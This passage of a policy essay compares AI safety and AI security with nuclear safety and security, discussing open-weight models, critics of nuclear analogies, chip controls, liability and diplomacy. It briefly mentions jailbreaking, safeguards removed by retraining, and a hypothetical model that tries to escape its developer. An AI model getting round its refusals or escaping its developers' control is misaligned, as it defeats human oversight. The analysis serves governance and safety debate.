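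### Copies and an unfinished safety discipline

Some companies publish their models' weights. This has no nuclear equivalent, since no government would let a company give away plutonium. Under the European code, a company can stop applying security measures to a model once anyone can download it. After that, the public depends on whatever safety the company built into the model. Users can remove that safety by retraining the model, so resistance to tampering is part of safety for a published model.

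AI alignment is also less developed than nuclear safety was when nuclear security joined it. Nuclear security staff could use safety calculations to choose vital areas, but AI security staff have no comparable account of how alignment fails, because nobody has a reliable one. The code leaves companies to define their own levels of risk and decide which are acceptable, and it describes finding the best methods as "an evolving challenge".

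Cybersecurity is more established than AI safety, so security could come to dominate safety, the reverse of the worry in the nuclear industry. The evidence so far is mixed. Qi and colleagues searched Meta's 2023 report on its Llama 2 language models and found "safety" 299 times but "security" only five times, never in a discussion of attacks on the model. The British institute's new name suggests that politicians may favour security.

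*From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025) draws a different lesson from nuclear history. It argues that early reactors were inherently unsafe designs with safety devices added, and that Chernobyl taught engineers to make the design itself safe. It recommends that developers likewise build human values into a model throughout training instead of correcting a finished model.

This is a sensible aim, but nuclear engineers still rely on added layers such as containment buildings. Sandia's work on small reactors also found that a design safe against accidents may not be safe against saboteurs. A model with thoroughly good values would still need protection, since a thief could copy it and train the values out.

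### Critics of nuclear analogies

*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, rejects the comparison, partly because AI is a general-purpose technology with uses throughout the economy, whereas the most politically important use of splitting the atom has been weapons. It also argues that a country that acquires even one crude nuclear bomb changes its position in the world at once, while the strategic value of AI rises gradually with its performance.

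The commentary's strongest point is that AI has no equivalent of plutonium or enriched uranium. Nobody can make a bomb without one of them, and few have either, so the nuclear regime works as a kind of export cartel. Advanced chips come closest, since one Taiwanese company dominates their manufacture, but smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers to China, other producers may catch up, and better algorithms reduce the need for them. Models are software that companies often want to spread. The commentary therefore favors building on existing standard-setting bodies, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization.

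Other researchers think control through chips is possible. Hatz cites Baker, who studied how governments verify nuclear arms agreements and argues that checking AI might become about as manageable if inspectors concentrate on hardware and engineers develop the methods in time. Hatz also answers the critics more generally, arguing that differences between two technologies can make a comparison more useful because people can learn from why a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

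The objection is convincing against an AI version of safeguards, which would depend on something that inspectors can count. It is much weaker against the comparison between safety and security. That comparison requires only that separate groups of people protect the same system from mishaps and from attackers, not that AI is a weapon or that anyone can control its ingredients. Other industries have the same division. Airlines reinforced cockpit doors against hijackers, and in 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot used one to lock out his captain before crashing the aircraft.

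### Reasons to keep the two fields distinct

Measures that fail against attackers may still be worth having. Users can often get round a chatbot's refusals by wording requests cleverly, a technique known as jailbreaking. The refusals still prevent a good deal of accidental harm, although Qi and colleagues note that some people conclude from jailbreaking that they are useless. Separate tests for ordinary users and attackers would show both the protection and the weakness. A company that judged everything by the worst case might drop measures that are easy to apply and help most people.

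Security can also be overlooked when safety is defined broadly. American makers of medical devices already had to manage safety risks when the Food and Drug Administration issued guidance in 2014 to make sure they also considered cybersecurity. Congress made this a legal requirement in 2022. Naming the two fields separately can thus keep people from neglecting the one they are more likely to forget.

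The law may also treat the two kinds of failure differently. In the United States, a company that released a model with no protective measures could be liable for the resulting harm. If the company had followed best practice and a user had deliberately defeated the measures, a court might find that the company had not caused the harm. Qi and colleagues stress that this law is unsettled, partly because there is no agreement on what good protection against such attacks looks like.

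Clear terms also help in diplomacy. The United States found it easier to share nuclear safety techniques with other countries than security techniques, which could reveal weaknesses in its own systems. Chinese and Russian each use one word for both safety and security, so negotiators had to spell out which they meant. An agreement on "AI safety" could cause similar confusion if one side thought the term included defence against hackers and the other did not.

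Much alignment research is public, so researchers elsewhere can test it. If the same managers ran alignment and security, they might restrict publication in both, as opponents of merging nuclear regulators fear. That is a good reason to have someone who understands alignment research decide what to publish, but a weaker reason to keep the teams from sharing information inside a company.

None of these arguments requires alignment and security to be managed separately. Lin and colleagues, who want a sharp distinction, also recommend mixed teams and a single framework for risk. But the distinction does not settle every case. Chris Sestito, who runs the AI security company HiddenLayer, warned Axios against sorting problems too rigidly into categories. A model that tries to escape is hard to classify, because it attacks its developer although no person intends an attack. If each team can reasonably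 assign that case to the other, the company has to decide beforehand who will handle it.
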